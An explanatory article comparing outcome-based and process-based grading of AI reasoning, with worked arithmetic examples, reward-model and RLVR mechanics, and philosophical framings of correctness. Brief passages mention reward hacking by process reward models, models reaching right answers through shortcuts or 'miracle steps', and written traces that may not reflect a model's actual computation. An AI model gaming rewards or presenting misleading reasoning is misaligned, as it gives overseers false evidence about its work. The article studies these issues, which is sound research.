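# Grading AI Reasoning by Its Outcome or by Its Process

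## What do grading by outcome and grading by process mean?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text before it gives a final answer. People who build or study these models can grade only the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or judge the steps that lead to it, which is called process supervision. Training for today's reasoning models relies heavily on checking answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer program can check them at almost no cost.

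### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters. In the longest phase of training, the model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces its own output, a grader returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs with a high reward more probable.

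The text a model writes before its final answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares two models' responses to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model, wrote only a poem. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, first wrote several paragraphs about bowls, fins, rhyme and clichés to avoid, and then a poem. On a harder problem, the trace can run to thousands of tokens. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common training format in which a pair of markers encloses the trace and a separate box contains the final answer, so a program can extract the answer and ignore the trace.

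### The two rewards

Let *x* stand for the task, *z*₁ to *z*ₜ (with *t* running up to *T*) for the steps of the trace, and *y* for the final answer. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, defines an outcome reward that depends on the task and the answer alone:

$$R_{\text{outcome}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker accepts } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The process reward adds up a score for each step:

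$$R_{\text{process}}(x, z_1, \dots, z_T, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here *r*ₜ is the score the grader gives step *t*, based on the task and the steps so far. The outcome formula does not include the trace, so two different traces that end in the same answer get the same reward.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that outcome grading is formally a special case of process grading, in which the whole output counts as one step. The division into steps is a convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on a new line, which gave human graders clear units to judge. If a trace is written in unstructured prose, somebody has to decide where each step ends.

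An invented problem shows how the outcome grade and the process grade can differ. Twelve boxes hold 8 pens each, and someone removes 6 pens. How many remain? A model writes "12 × 8 = 98" and then "98 − 6 = 90". The answer, 90, is correct, but both steps are wrong. 12 × 8 is 96 and 98 − 6 is 92, so the two errors cancel. The table shows the grades for this solution and three others, with a process score of 1 for each correct step and 0 for each incorrect one.

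| What the model writes | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 6 = 90 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 90 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 80 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 6 = 92 | 0 | 0, or 1 if the grader judges each line alone |

Outcome grading gives the solution with cancelling errors the same score as the sound solution, and it gives the third solution no credit for a correct multiplication. In the last row, the subtraction is correct as arithmetic but starts from a wrong number, so process grading needs a rule for whether to count it as correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked human annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that the model would have to undo before it could reach the correct solution.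 They counted every step from that point on as incorrect, so under their rule the last solution scores 0.

A false positive is a solution that passes because its answer is correct, although its reasoning is unsound. Real models produce them, and Uesato and colleagues give an example. In the problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model reached the correct answer of 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". Its arithmetic was right, so even a program that checked every calculation in the trace would have accepted the solution.

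### Reward models

A program that checks outcomes can be very simple. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems used in much of this research, every final answer is a whole number, so the program only has to compare two strings of digits. No comparably simple program can determine whether a step of reasoning is correct, so process supervision began with people reading traces, which is slow. Checking outcomes also requires an answer key, which exists for training problems but not for the questions that users bring. Researchers address both problems with reward models, which learn to predict the grade.

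An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one and called it a "verifier". They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. They noted that some solutions labelled correct would contain flawed reasoning. The pens solution would be one of them. Uesato and colleagues trained a version in which every step gets the final answer's label, so the step "12 × 8 = 98" would be labelled correct.

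The term sometimes has a wider meaning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) applies it to any model that gives a complete response a single score, including models that score how much people like the response.

A process reward model scores each step. Its training labels come from judgements of the steps, and for the pens solution both labels would be "incorrect". Lightman and colleagues asked their annotators to mark each step positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), and to stop at the first negative step. Their annotators would have marked "12 × 8 = 98" as negative and stopped there. When a solution has no mistake, these labels give the same information as a reliable outcome label, but when it has one, they also show where the first mistake is.

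There are several ways besides summing to combine the step scores into one score for the solution. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes counting the steps that the reward model classifies as correct, and summing the logarithms of the steps' probabilities of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities, which ranks solutions exactly as the sum of logarithms does, and tried using the lowest probability as an alternative. A count can favor a long flawed solution over a short correct one, since a ten-step solution with one wrong step scores 9 and a flawless two-step solution scores 2. With multiplication, a single step with a probability near zero brings the whole score near zero, which suits mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate an argument. But multiplication also slightly favors short correct solutions over long ones, because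 each further step multiplies the score by a number below one.

Labeling the steps of a solution takes far more work than labeling its final answer. Uesato and colleagues estimate that a final answer provides one to four tokens of supervision per question, while a full worked solution provides hundreds. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) ranks fixed rules as the cheapest option, outcome reward models next, and process reward models as by far the most expensive.

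Process supervision does not require a score. Uesato and colleagues also use the term for training a model to imitate worked solutions written by people, because the model imitates every step and not just the last line.

Both kinds of reward model give estimates, which can be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts these models with a trustworthy checking program, whose rewards are reliable but sparse because they come once per solution and don't show which steps helped. Process reward models give feedback at every step, but they can be biased and are open to reward hacking, which is earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

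### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

When a program can check the result, developers can use that program instead of a reward model to set the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for the later training of reasoning models. Lambert, who worked on the project that introduced the name, describes how it works. The model produces several answers to each of many questions, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely. This process repeats over the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. He names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use the method successfully.

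In mathematics, the grading program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the key. For code, it runs the model's program against a set of tests and gives a reward of either 1 for passing all of them or a fraction proportional to the number passed. Partial credit is still outcome supervision, since the tests check only what the finished program does, not how the model arrived at it. Code is also why the method's name includes the word "verifiable". Lambert recalls that it was nearly called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but many different programs can solve the same problem, and tests can check any of them without a reference answer.

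The pens problem shows how a grade changes the model. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, takes the reward for each answer in a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the model gives four answers: the one with cancelling errors, two sound ones, and the one that ends "96 − 6 = 80". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each answer of 90 gets about +0.58 and the answer of 80 gets about −1.73. The basic form of GRPO applies that one number to every token of the answer. Training therefore encourages the false line "12 × 8 = 98" as much as the sound solutions, and discourages the true line "12 × 8 = 96" in the fourth answer as much as the mistake after it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training with an outcome reward needs many samples to average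 out such accidents, whereas a process reward could treat the two lines differently from the start.

### Three uses of a grade

A grade can be used to train a model, or to choose among several answers to the same question without changing the model. Cobbe and colleagues had their model write 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one that the verifier scored highest, a method known as best-of-N. Majority voting is a simpler alternative that takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model.

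Grades can also be used to evaluate a finished model. Uesato and colleagues report two error rates for each of their models. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. The pens solution counts as a trace error but not as a final-answer error.

A single experiment can grade by process for one purpose and by outcome for another. Lightman and colleagues, for example, compared outcome and process supervision of a reward model. They did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that writes the solutions. The reward model only picked a solution from a pool, and the pick counted as right if its final answer was correct. Their study is therefore evidence about using process grades to choose solutions, with success measured by outcome.

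Grading mistakes also do different damage in each use. In evaluation, a false positive inflates the reported score. In selection, the search can systematically find wrong solutions that the grader scores highly. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declined, and they attributed the decline to such solutions. In training, the mistake becomes part of what the model learns.

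### Three things called "process"

So far, "process" has meant the written trace, the text that annotators read and process reward models score. It can also mean the computation inside the network, the arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers that produces each token. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent that computation. A network could in principle arrive at 90 through sound internal computation and still write "98" along the way, and a grader who reads only the text could not tell.

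In a third usage, a process is a procedure that people design in advance. The research organisation Ought uses the word partly in this sense. Its *Factored Cognition* describes using programs called "recipes" to break a task into many small, mostly independent subtasks. A recipe for the pens problem might use one model call to multiply the number of boxes by the pens in each, and another to subtract the pens that someone removed. The designer chooses these steps, whereas the model generates the steps of an ordinary trace itself. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) places systems that improve only through an overall measure of success at the opposite end of the scale from process-based ones. One example is MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human examples or hard-coded rules.

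The meanings overlap in places. If each subtask goes to a separate call and the next call sees only the written result, the text carries the work from one step to the next. Uesato and colleagues exempt strictly modular systems from their caution for this reason. Most reasoning models do not work this way. From here on, "process" means the written trace unless otherwise specified.

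## When does a task fix what counts as correct?

Anyone who can do arithmetic can work out the answer to the pens problem before a model attempts it. Many requests people bring to a reasoning model have no answer key. Someone might ask for a recommendation on whether to leave a secure job and retrain as a nurse. Part of the difficulty is deciding what should count, such as how much lower pay matters compared with work the person would find worthwhile.

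Reasoning is calculative when the task sets the standard for a correct result. In noncalculative reasoning, the task does not settle what a good result is, so the reasoner has to work out part of the standard while trying to meet it. Difficulty does not determine which kind of reasoning a task requires. An olympiad problem is calculative even if almost no one can solve it, and deciding what to write in a short letter of condolence is noncalculative.

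The word "calculative" has older uses that don't match this one. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle used it for the part of the mind that deliberates about things that could be otherwise, and contrasted this with a "scientific" part concerned with things that cannot change. In his terms the question about nursing would be calculative and the pens problem would not, which is nearly the reverse of the usage here. Heidegger's contrast between calculative and meditative thinking is closer. But as Orange Pill Wiki's *Calculative vs Meditative Thinking* summarizes it, someone thinking meditatively does not try to solve the question, whereas someone reasoning noncalculatively does, since the would-be nurse still has to decide.

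### Four questions about a task

A task can have a definite standard of correctness and still be a poor candidate for outcome grading. Four questions help to tell whether the result alone is a fair basis for the grade:

1. Can someone state the standard before work begins?
2. Can a grader apply it to the result without looking at the route?
3. Does meeting it amount to doing the whole task well?
4. Can a grader apply it reliably?

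If nobody can state the standard in advance, the reasoning is at least partly noncalculative. A calculative task can still fail on any of the remaining points, as most tasks in the table do.

| Task | Stated in advance? | Applies to the result alone? | Covers the whole task? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only the quotient matters | Yes |
| Proof of a given theorem | Yes | No, the result consists of reasoning | Mostly | Yes in a formal language, less so in prose |
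| Bug fix | Mostly, as tests | Yes | As far as the tests reach | Yes |
| Medical diagnosis | Yes | Yes | No | For some diseases |
| Forecast | Yes | Yes | Poorly for one forecast, better for many | Yes, after the event |
| Moral dilemma | In part | No | No | Graders may disagree |
| Choice of a research question | In part | In part, years later | No | No |

For 1,000 ÷ 37, the correct result is 27 with remainder 1. A program can confirm this by checking that 37 × 27 + 1 equals 1,000 and that the remainder is smaller than 37. But grading only the result is fair only for some purposes. If a teacher sets the problem to find out whether a pupil has learned the method, the working matters, and a pupil who copied the answer has not done what the teacher wanted. Whether a correct result is all the task requires depends on why somebody set it, which may not be clear from the wording of the problem.

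Proving a given theorem is calculative too, because the statement and the rules of inference are fixed before anyone starts. But the proof is itself a piece of reasoning, so a grader can ignore the prover's scratch work but must check the steps of the proof. A program can check every step if the proof is written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A proof in ordinary prose needs an expert reader, who may overlook a gap.

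Developers usually define a correct bug fix by a set of tests. The test that exposed the bug has to pass, and the tests that passed before have to keep passing. A computer applies these tests reliably, but they may not cover enough cases. Suppose a shipping calculator crashes on an order of zero items. A patch that returns a fee of $5 for that input stops the crash and may pass every test, but it charges customers $5 for an empty order. *What is AI reasoning?*, a conference presentation (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026), quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and not their absence. The tests are a proxy standard, a checkable measure that stands in for what developers care about, which is whether the program works.

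Diagnostic questions also have factual answers. A patient either has appendicitis or doesn't, and a pathologist who examines the removed appendix can usually tell. But the doctor's task involves more than naming the right disease. A doctor who guessed appendicitis without ruling out a more dangerous condition put the patient at risk, even if the guess was right. A doctor can also follow the evidence to the most likely disease and be wrong because the patient has a rare one. For some conditions, no later examination can confirm the diagnosis, so graders have to compare it with another doctor's opinion.

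Forecasts show how much can depend on the number of results. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the chance of rain is really 0.7 every day. One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 1. On a rainy day the careful forecaster scores 0.09 and the overconfident one scores 0, so the worse forecast gets the better grade, and this happens on seven days out of ten. On dry days the scores are 0.49 and 1. The long-run averages are

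$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.30,$$

which puts the careful forecaster ahead. Developers who train a model on thousands of resolved forecasts can therefore get useful information from outcomes, while a user who checks a single forecast learns very little about how good it was.

One example of a moral dilemma is a woman deciding whether to move her father to a care home. He has dementia, lives alone and has started leaving the gas on, but he has always said that he wants to die in his own house. Anyone could list considerations in advance, including his safety, his earlier wishes and the strain on her, but she is asking how much each should count. A grader can learn little from the verdict "move him" alone, because a person could reach it through careful thought about the father or through impatience to sell the house. If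 several graders agreed on the verdict, that would show only that they share an opinion, because the task supplies nothing else to check it against.

Choosing a research question is similar, even in mathematics. andreiski points out in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* that there are too many true statements to prove them all (1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on), so mathematicians have to decide which ones are worth the effort. A funder could wait ten years and count citations, but citations are a proxy standard, and by then the research may have changed what people in the field consider important.

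The failures in the table need different remedies. When the result consists of reasoning, the grader can read it. More tests can check more of what a bug fix does, and a grader can wait for the outcome of a forecast. But a more skilled or more patient grader would not help much with the question about the father, because there is no agreed standard to apply.

### Rawls on procedures and their results

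Rawls (1999) draws a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice*. He sorts cases by whether there is a criterion for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and whether some procedure is sure to meet it.

Perfect procedural justice has a criterion for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to produce it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally among several people. One person cuts it and takes the last piece, so the cutter makes the pieces equal to get the largest share possible. Long division has the same structure, since anyone who follows the method without error will get the right quotient. A grader could check either the quotient or every step and would reach the same verdict on any flawless solution, but checking the quotient takes less work. Uesato and colleagues expected outcome and process feedback to align more closely in mathematics than in other domains,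 although their experiments covered only mathematics.

A criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offense, a criterion that is independent of the trial. No feasible set of rules guarantees this result, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person because of an unlucky combination of circumstances. Diagnosis has the same structure, and so does most of what a reasoning model does in mathematics, because its trace is a fallible way to reach an answer whose correctness doesn't depend on the trace. Grading the outcome in such cases requires knowing the truth. Neither a jury nor a user with a new problem knows it, so they have to judge the quality of the procedure instead.

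Pure procedural justice has no independent criterion for a correct outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the distribution of money at the end is fair, whatever it is. Rawls adds that the bets must actually take place, so nobody can defend a distribution by pointing out that fair bets could have produced it. Outcome grading would be impossible here, because no distribution is right or wrong in itself. If reasoning worked this way, a trace that a model wrote after reaching its answer in order to justify it would be worthless, however sensible it looked.

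Moral dilemmas like the woman's do not fit pure procedural justice, because deliberating well does not by itself make the conclusion right. She could think carefully and honestly about her father and still reach a decision that she later has good reason to call a mistake, whereas a gambler who loses fair bets has no comparable complaint about the result. Her dilemma doesn't fit the trial either, since nobody can state the criterion for the right decision as they can for a right verdict. Rawls was describing social institutions and did not offer his cases as a complete classification of reasoning.

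Newey (2012) argues that, even for institutions, none of the three categories gives a satisfactory account of procedural justice, and objects that the imperfect kind assumes there could be an authoritative source of justice other than procedures. A milder version of this objection applies to answer keys. Someone produced the key by working through the problem, so the grader's "independent" criterion is itself the output of a fallible procedure. This hardly matters in arithmetic, where many people can repeat the work and get the same number, but it may matter a good deal in a specialist medical case.

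Legal theorists also disagree about why procedures matter. According to the Blog of the APA's *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures* (2024), instrumentalists such as Ronald Dworkin value legal procedures because they reduce errors, while non-instrumentalists such as Denise Meyerson hold that procedures also promote some value independent of reducing errors. The same disagreement can arise about process grading. Someone who wants sound steps only because they lead to correct answers has no reason to collect step labels once a program can check the answers easily and completely, but someone who thinks people receiving advice are owed good reasons would still want to grade the reasons.

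### Simon on two kinds of rationality

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon studied decisions too complex to get exactly right. His *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) calls behavior substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals within given constraints, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation." Economists had mostly studied the substantive kind and psychologists the procedural kind, and he thought that using the word "rational" for both had hidden the difference.

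His example of substantive rationality is the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. In a simplified form, with *x*ᵢ for the amount of food *i*, *p*ᵢ for its price, *a*ᵢⱼ for the amount of nutrient *j* in one unit of it and *b*ⱼ for the minimum intake of that nutrient, the problem is to

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_i p_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij} x_i \ge b_j \ \text{ for every nutrient } j, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

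A standard algorithm finds the answer, and Simon remarks that, given the goal and the definition of adequate nutrition, there is only one substantively rational solution. A grader who has that solution does not need to know how anyone found it. But someone first has to set the values of *b*ⱼ and decide to care about cost rather than taste.

The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, also has a best answer, but the number of possible routes grows very rapidly with the number of cities. For 20 cities it is 19!/2, or about 61 quadrillion. Simon thought it infeasible to compute the optimum for problems of any substantial size, and concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient procedures for finding good solutions. He saw chess the same way. Apart from catalogues of opening moves, chess books mostly teach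 how to examine a position. Expert players seldom consider even 100 branches before moving, and they stop when a move looks good enough.

In both examples, the grader has an easier job than the solver. A grader can tell that a route of 412 kilometers is better than one of 430 without knowing the shortest route, so a program could use the length as an outcome reward without examining the search. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and MuZero learned from such results. But the grader cannot easily tell whether a particular move was the best one available, because a player can win despite a bad move. When the best answer is unknown, a grader can't use a key that lists it, but can still grade results by degree.

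Simon also reports experiments in which a poor method often earns a reward. Subjects see a random sequence of two symbols, one of which appears 70% of the time, and earn a reward for each correct guess of the next symbol. The best method is always to guess the common symbol, which is right 70% of the time. Almost nobody does this. People look for patterns and guess each symbol about as often as it appears, so they are right only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). When someone guesses the rare symbol and it comes up, a grader who sees only that trial will reward a mistake in method.

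All of these problems come with a goal, and so do the business decisions Simon discusses. The managers already knew they wanted profit and needed help with procedures, such as measuring what an extra dollar of advertising brought in. Simon's definition of procedural rationality is broad enough to cover the woman deciding about her father, since deliberation about ends can be appropriate or careless. But the reasoners in his examples know their goal and can't compute how to reach it. Their tasks are calculative ones that are hard to solve or hard to grade, and a faster computer would help with many of them.

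### Do mathematics and philosophy really differ?

In an essay, andreiski accepts that sorting AI tasks into "objective" and "subjective" is useful but finds it misleading. andreiski raises two difficulties with drawing any sharp line between tasks that have a fixed standard and tasks that don't.

One difficulty is that mathematicians revise their standards. The essay takes its main example from Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which follows the history of the formula *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians offered proofs of the formula, and then somebody produced a solid with a hole through it. Four bars with a diamond-shaped cross-section, joined at the corners like a picture frame, have 16 vertices, 32 edges and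 16 faces, so *V* − *E* + *F* = 0.

Mathematicians can respond by denying that the frame is a polyhedron, restricting the theorem to solids without holes, or looking for the step in the proof that assumed there were no holes. On Lakatos's account, they go back and forth between such responses, and the theorem, its proof and the concept of a polyhedron all change together. They also try not to assume so much that the theorem becomes narrow and dull. No earlier definition determined which response they should choose.

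Given a line and a point not on it, how many lines through the point never meet the first line? In Euclid's geometry the answer is one. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently developed a consistent geometry in which there are many, and in elliptic geometry there are none. So here too, an answer key with "one" is right only if the question specifies Euclid's axioms.

These examples count against treating mathematics as entirely calculative. They are weaker evidence against distinguishing calculative tasks from noncalculative ones. Counting *V* − *E* + *F* for a cube is calculative, and so is proving the formula for solids that meet a stated definition. Mathematicians also decide what the definition should be, which is noncalculative. The history does show that a standard fixed by a task depends on earlier decisions that people could reopen. A checking program built on today's definitions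 would reject an answer based on a better definition that nobody had adopted yet.

The other difficulty is that philosophers have standards, even though they disagree about conclusions. The essay compares two arguments for free will. The first is that people undeniably experience themselves as the authors of their actions, so they have free will. The second is that prior events may cause everything a person does, but the freedom people care about is the ability to act on their own reasons without compulsion, which such causes do not take away. Andreiski expects most readers to find the second argument better, although both reach the same conclusion.

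That expectation is plausible, though the essay offers no survey to support it. If it is right, noncalculative reasoning has standards that graders of philosophical work can use, but those standards apply to the argument rather than its conclusion. An outcome grader who sees only "we have free will" has to give both arguments the same mark, so the example supports the concern about grading such work by its conclusion.

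The standards also leave some disagreements unsettled. The essay cites the philosopher David Chalmers's observation that a reasonable person can usually avoid a philosophical argument's conclusion by denying one of its premises. An opponent of the second argument would deny that acting on one's own reasons is all people care about in free will. A grader can see that the argument identifies its target and connects its premises to its conclusion, but still have no agreed way to decide whether that premise is true. Mathematicians sometimes face a similar problem with the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite collections that fits some intuitions and conflicts with others. The essay suggests that they mostly investigate what follows with and without it.

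Andreiski prefers the terms "working within norms" and "working on norms", and links them to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning computes inside a fixed framework, while judgment involves ethical commitment and responsibility for the situation at hand. Working within norms is broader than calculative reasoning. For example, a critic who judges poems by the standards of an established tradition works within norms, but those standards may not settle which of two poems is better.

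### Tasks that contain both

Most tasks contain both kinds of reasoning, so sorting whole tasks into two groups is of limited use. Historians have to get dates and documents right, but they also have to decide whether a history of the Industrial Revolution should center on inventors, factory workers or the colonies that supplied raw materials. A developer who fixes a bug may first have to decide whether the reported behavior is a bug or something users rely on. Even the diet problem began with someone's view of what adequate nutrition is.

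The four questions still work when applied to parts of a task. Suppose a model advises the woman about her father and includes the cost of a care home at $6,500 a month for three years. A program can check that the total is $234,000. If the model writes $23,400, the advice has a serious flaw, however good the rest is. A correct total shows only that this part is right. Such checks can reveal bad answers to open-ended questions, but they don't show that the remaining answers are good.

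Dividing a task also causes problems when some parts matter more than others. The arithmetic is the easiest part of the advice to grade and probably the least important to the woman. If a developer rewards only what a program can check, the grade covers a small share of what she needed, and the developer may forget this because the grade is precise. Some parts also can't be cleanly separated. Whether three years is the right period to budget for depends on how long she thinks her father would want to live that way, which is part of the moral question.

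### Does reasoning have to follow rules?

The discussion so far has assumed that noncalculative reasoning is reasoning. One recent definition puts that in question. Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, argue that AI researchers claim to measure reasoning without defining it, and propose that reasoning is a process of exact rule application. The reasoner's state at step *t* has three components, namely its beliefs *B*ₜ, its evidence *E*ₜ and its set of rules *R*ₜ. At each step a "local" rule *r*ᴸ updates the beliefs and a "meta" rule *r*ᴹ updates the rules themselves:

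$$B_{t+1} = r^{L}(B_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad R_{t+1} = r^{M}(R_t, B_{t+1}, E_{t+1}).$$

A step is valid if and only if it comes from applying one of the current rules to the current state. The reasoner must execute the rule exactly every time. Rules may handle uncertainty, and a system may learn them from data. A valid step is sound if its premises are also true by some external assessment.

Lawrence and Maasch use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that produces text resembling reasoning without a valid mechanism behind it. Correct answers cannot rule this out, because the system may have memorized or guessed them. A convincing trace cannot rule it out either, because it may not match the model's internal computation. So on their view, neither grading the outcome nor grading the written steps establishes that a model reasons. They accept that a zombie is good enough for some uses, but not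 where conditions change, rare events matter or mistakes are dangerous.

The definition allows more noncalculative reasoning than it first appears to. A reasoner can revise its rules and select them in any way, and the selection is where, according to the paper, "agency, intelligence, or creativity" can play a role. A footnote adds that two people with conflicting moral frameworks can both reason validly and reach different conclusions, provided that each applies their own rules exactly. For example, the woman might hold that one should move a parent who is in serious danger, while her brother holds that a parent's settled wishes come first, and both could meet the definition.

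But that leaves out most of what one would want to assess. They disagree about which principle to apply, and under this definition validity does not depend on that choice. The paper says a process remains valid even if the reasoner picks its rules at random. Even a program that answers "4" to every query, an example from the paper, trivially satisfies the definition. Soundness would exclude that program in arithmetic, where there is an external standard. The woman's case may have no such standard, and the paper acknowledges that ground truth may not exist.

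It is also unclear whether mathematicians were applying a meta rule when they revised their rules to deal with the solid with a hole. If any function from one set of rules to another counts as a meta rule, the definition excludes very little, because any change can be described afterwards as the output of such a function. A stricter reading would require the reasoner to have had the meta rule beforehand, but this may exclude some of the most admired reasoning in mathematics. The paper says that reasoners generally select rules "with some justification" before using them, which suggests the stricter reading but doesn't settle cases where the justification is itself disputed.

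Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a model performs a kind of reasoning when it imitates thinking out loud, tests the paths it produces and corrects itself, even if it lacks human understanding. They concede that this reasoning is brittle because it lacks common sense and grounding in the world. Their main evidence is that the method solves problems, which is most persuasive where someone can tell whether a problem has been solved. For the woman's question, the fact that a model can produce and revise several lines of thought does not show that it has given the right weight to her father's wishes.

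## When is a correct answer good evidence of sound reasoning?

As the pens problem showed, unsound reasoning can reach the right answer, so a grader who sees only the answer has indirect evidence about the reasoning. That evidence is weaker the more often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer.

### The Bayes calculation

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, and 100 of them are sound, meaning that every step is justified. Assume for now that sound solutions always end in the right answer. If the problems are yes/no questions and the unsound solutions are right half the time, as guesses would be, then 450 of the other 900 are also right. A grader that checks only the final answer accepts 550 solutions, of which only 100, or about 18%, are sound.

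Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in, puts this in general form. Let *s* be the share of solutions that are sound and *q* the rate at which unsound solutions reach the right answer. Then

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{correct})} = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)q}.$$

If the answer is a three-digit number from 000 to 999 and the unsound solutions are random guesses, *q* is 0.001. About one of the 900 unsound solutions is then right, and the probability that a correct solution is sound is about 0.99. If the unsound solutions instead use a shortcut that works 30% of the time, 270 of them are right and the probability falls to 100/370, or about 0.27, even though the answer still has three digits.

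| Share of sound solutions (*s*) | Coin toss (*q* = 0.5) | Shortcut (*q* = 0.3) | Three-digit guess (*q* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | over 0.999 |

A correct answer multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by 1/*q*, which is 2 for the coin toss, about 3.3 for the shortcut and 1,000 for the three-digit guess.

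The share of sound solutions matters too. It falls on harder problems, so a correct answer to a hard problem is weaker evidence unless *q* falls as well. Consistent with this, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the false positive rate rose with benchmark difficulty when a reward model chose the best of 256 solutions from a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model. A specialized 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model also had a lower rate than a general 70-billion-parameter model, so a model's size is a poor guide to how much to trust its correct answers.

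Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Researchers often use Pass@*K*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *K* attempts gives the right answer. If the attempts are independent guesses, each with probability *q* of being right, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ. With *q* = 0.001 and 1,024 attempts, a model that only guessed would be credited with solving about 64% of problems with three-digit answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct.

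### Why shortcuts are worse than guesses

Developers can make guessing nearly useless by asking questions with many possible answers. This doesn't help much against shortcuts, because shortcuts use features of the problem that correlate with the answer. For example, someone asked for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 40 meters might assume, without any argument, that the best rectangle is a square, and correctly answer 100 square meters. The same assumption works in many textbook problems that treat all the sides alike. It fails if one side is an existing wall and the 40 meters of fence only have to cover the other three. The best rectangle is then 20 by 10 meters, with an area of 200 square meters, while the square's area is only about 178.

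Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected shortcuts and lucky errors of this kind. Four annotators examined correct answers with flawed reasoning from a four-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards. The most common flaw, in 34 of the 131 cases they counted, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out that *x* is zero. In other cases, the model tested a few numbers and declared a general rule, or assumed that the largest triangle was equilateral, which happened to be true. In 21 cases, the correct result appeared after confused steps that did not lead to it, which the researchers call a "miracle step". In a separate set of olympiad solutions, human annotators for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) attributed most of the flawed reasoning to logical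 fallacies and guessing.

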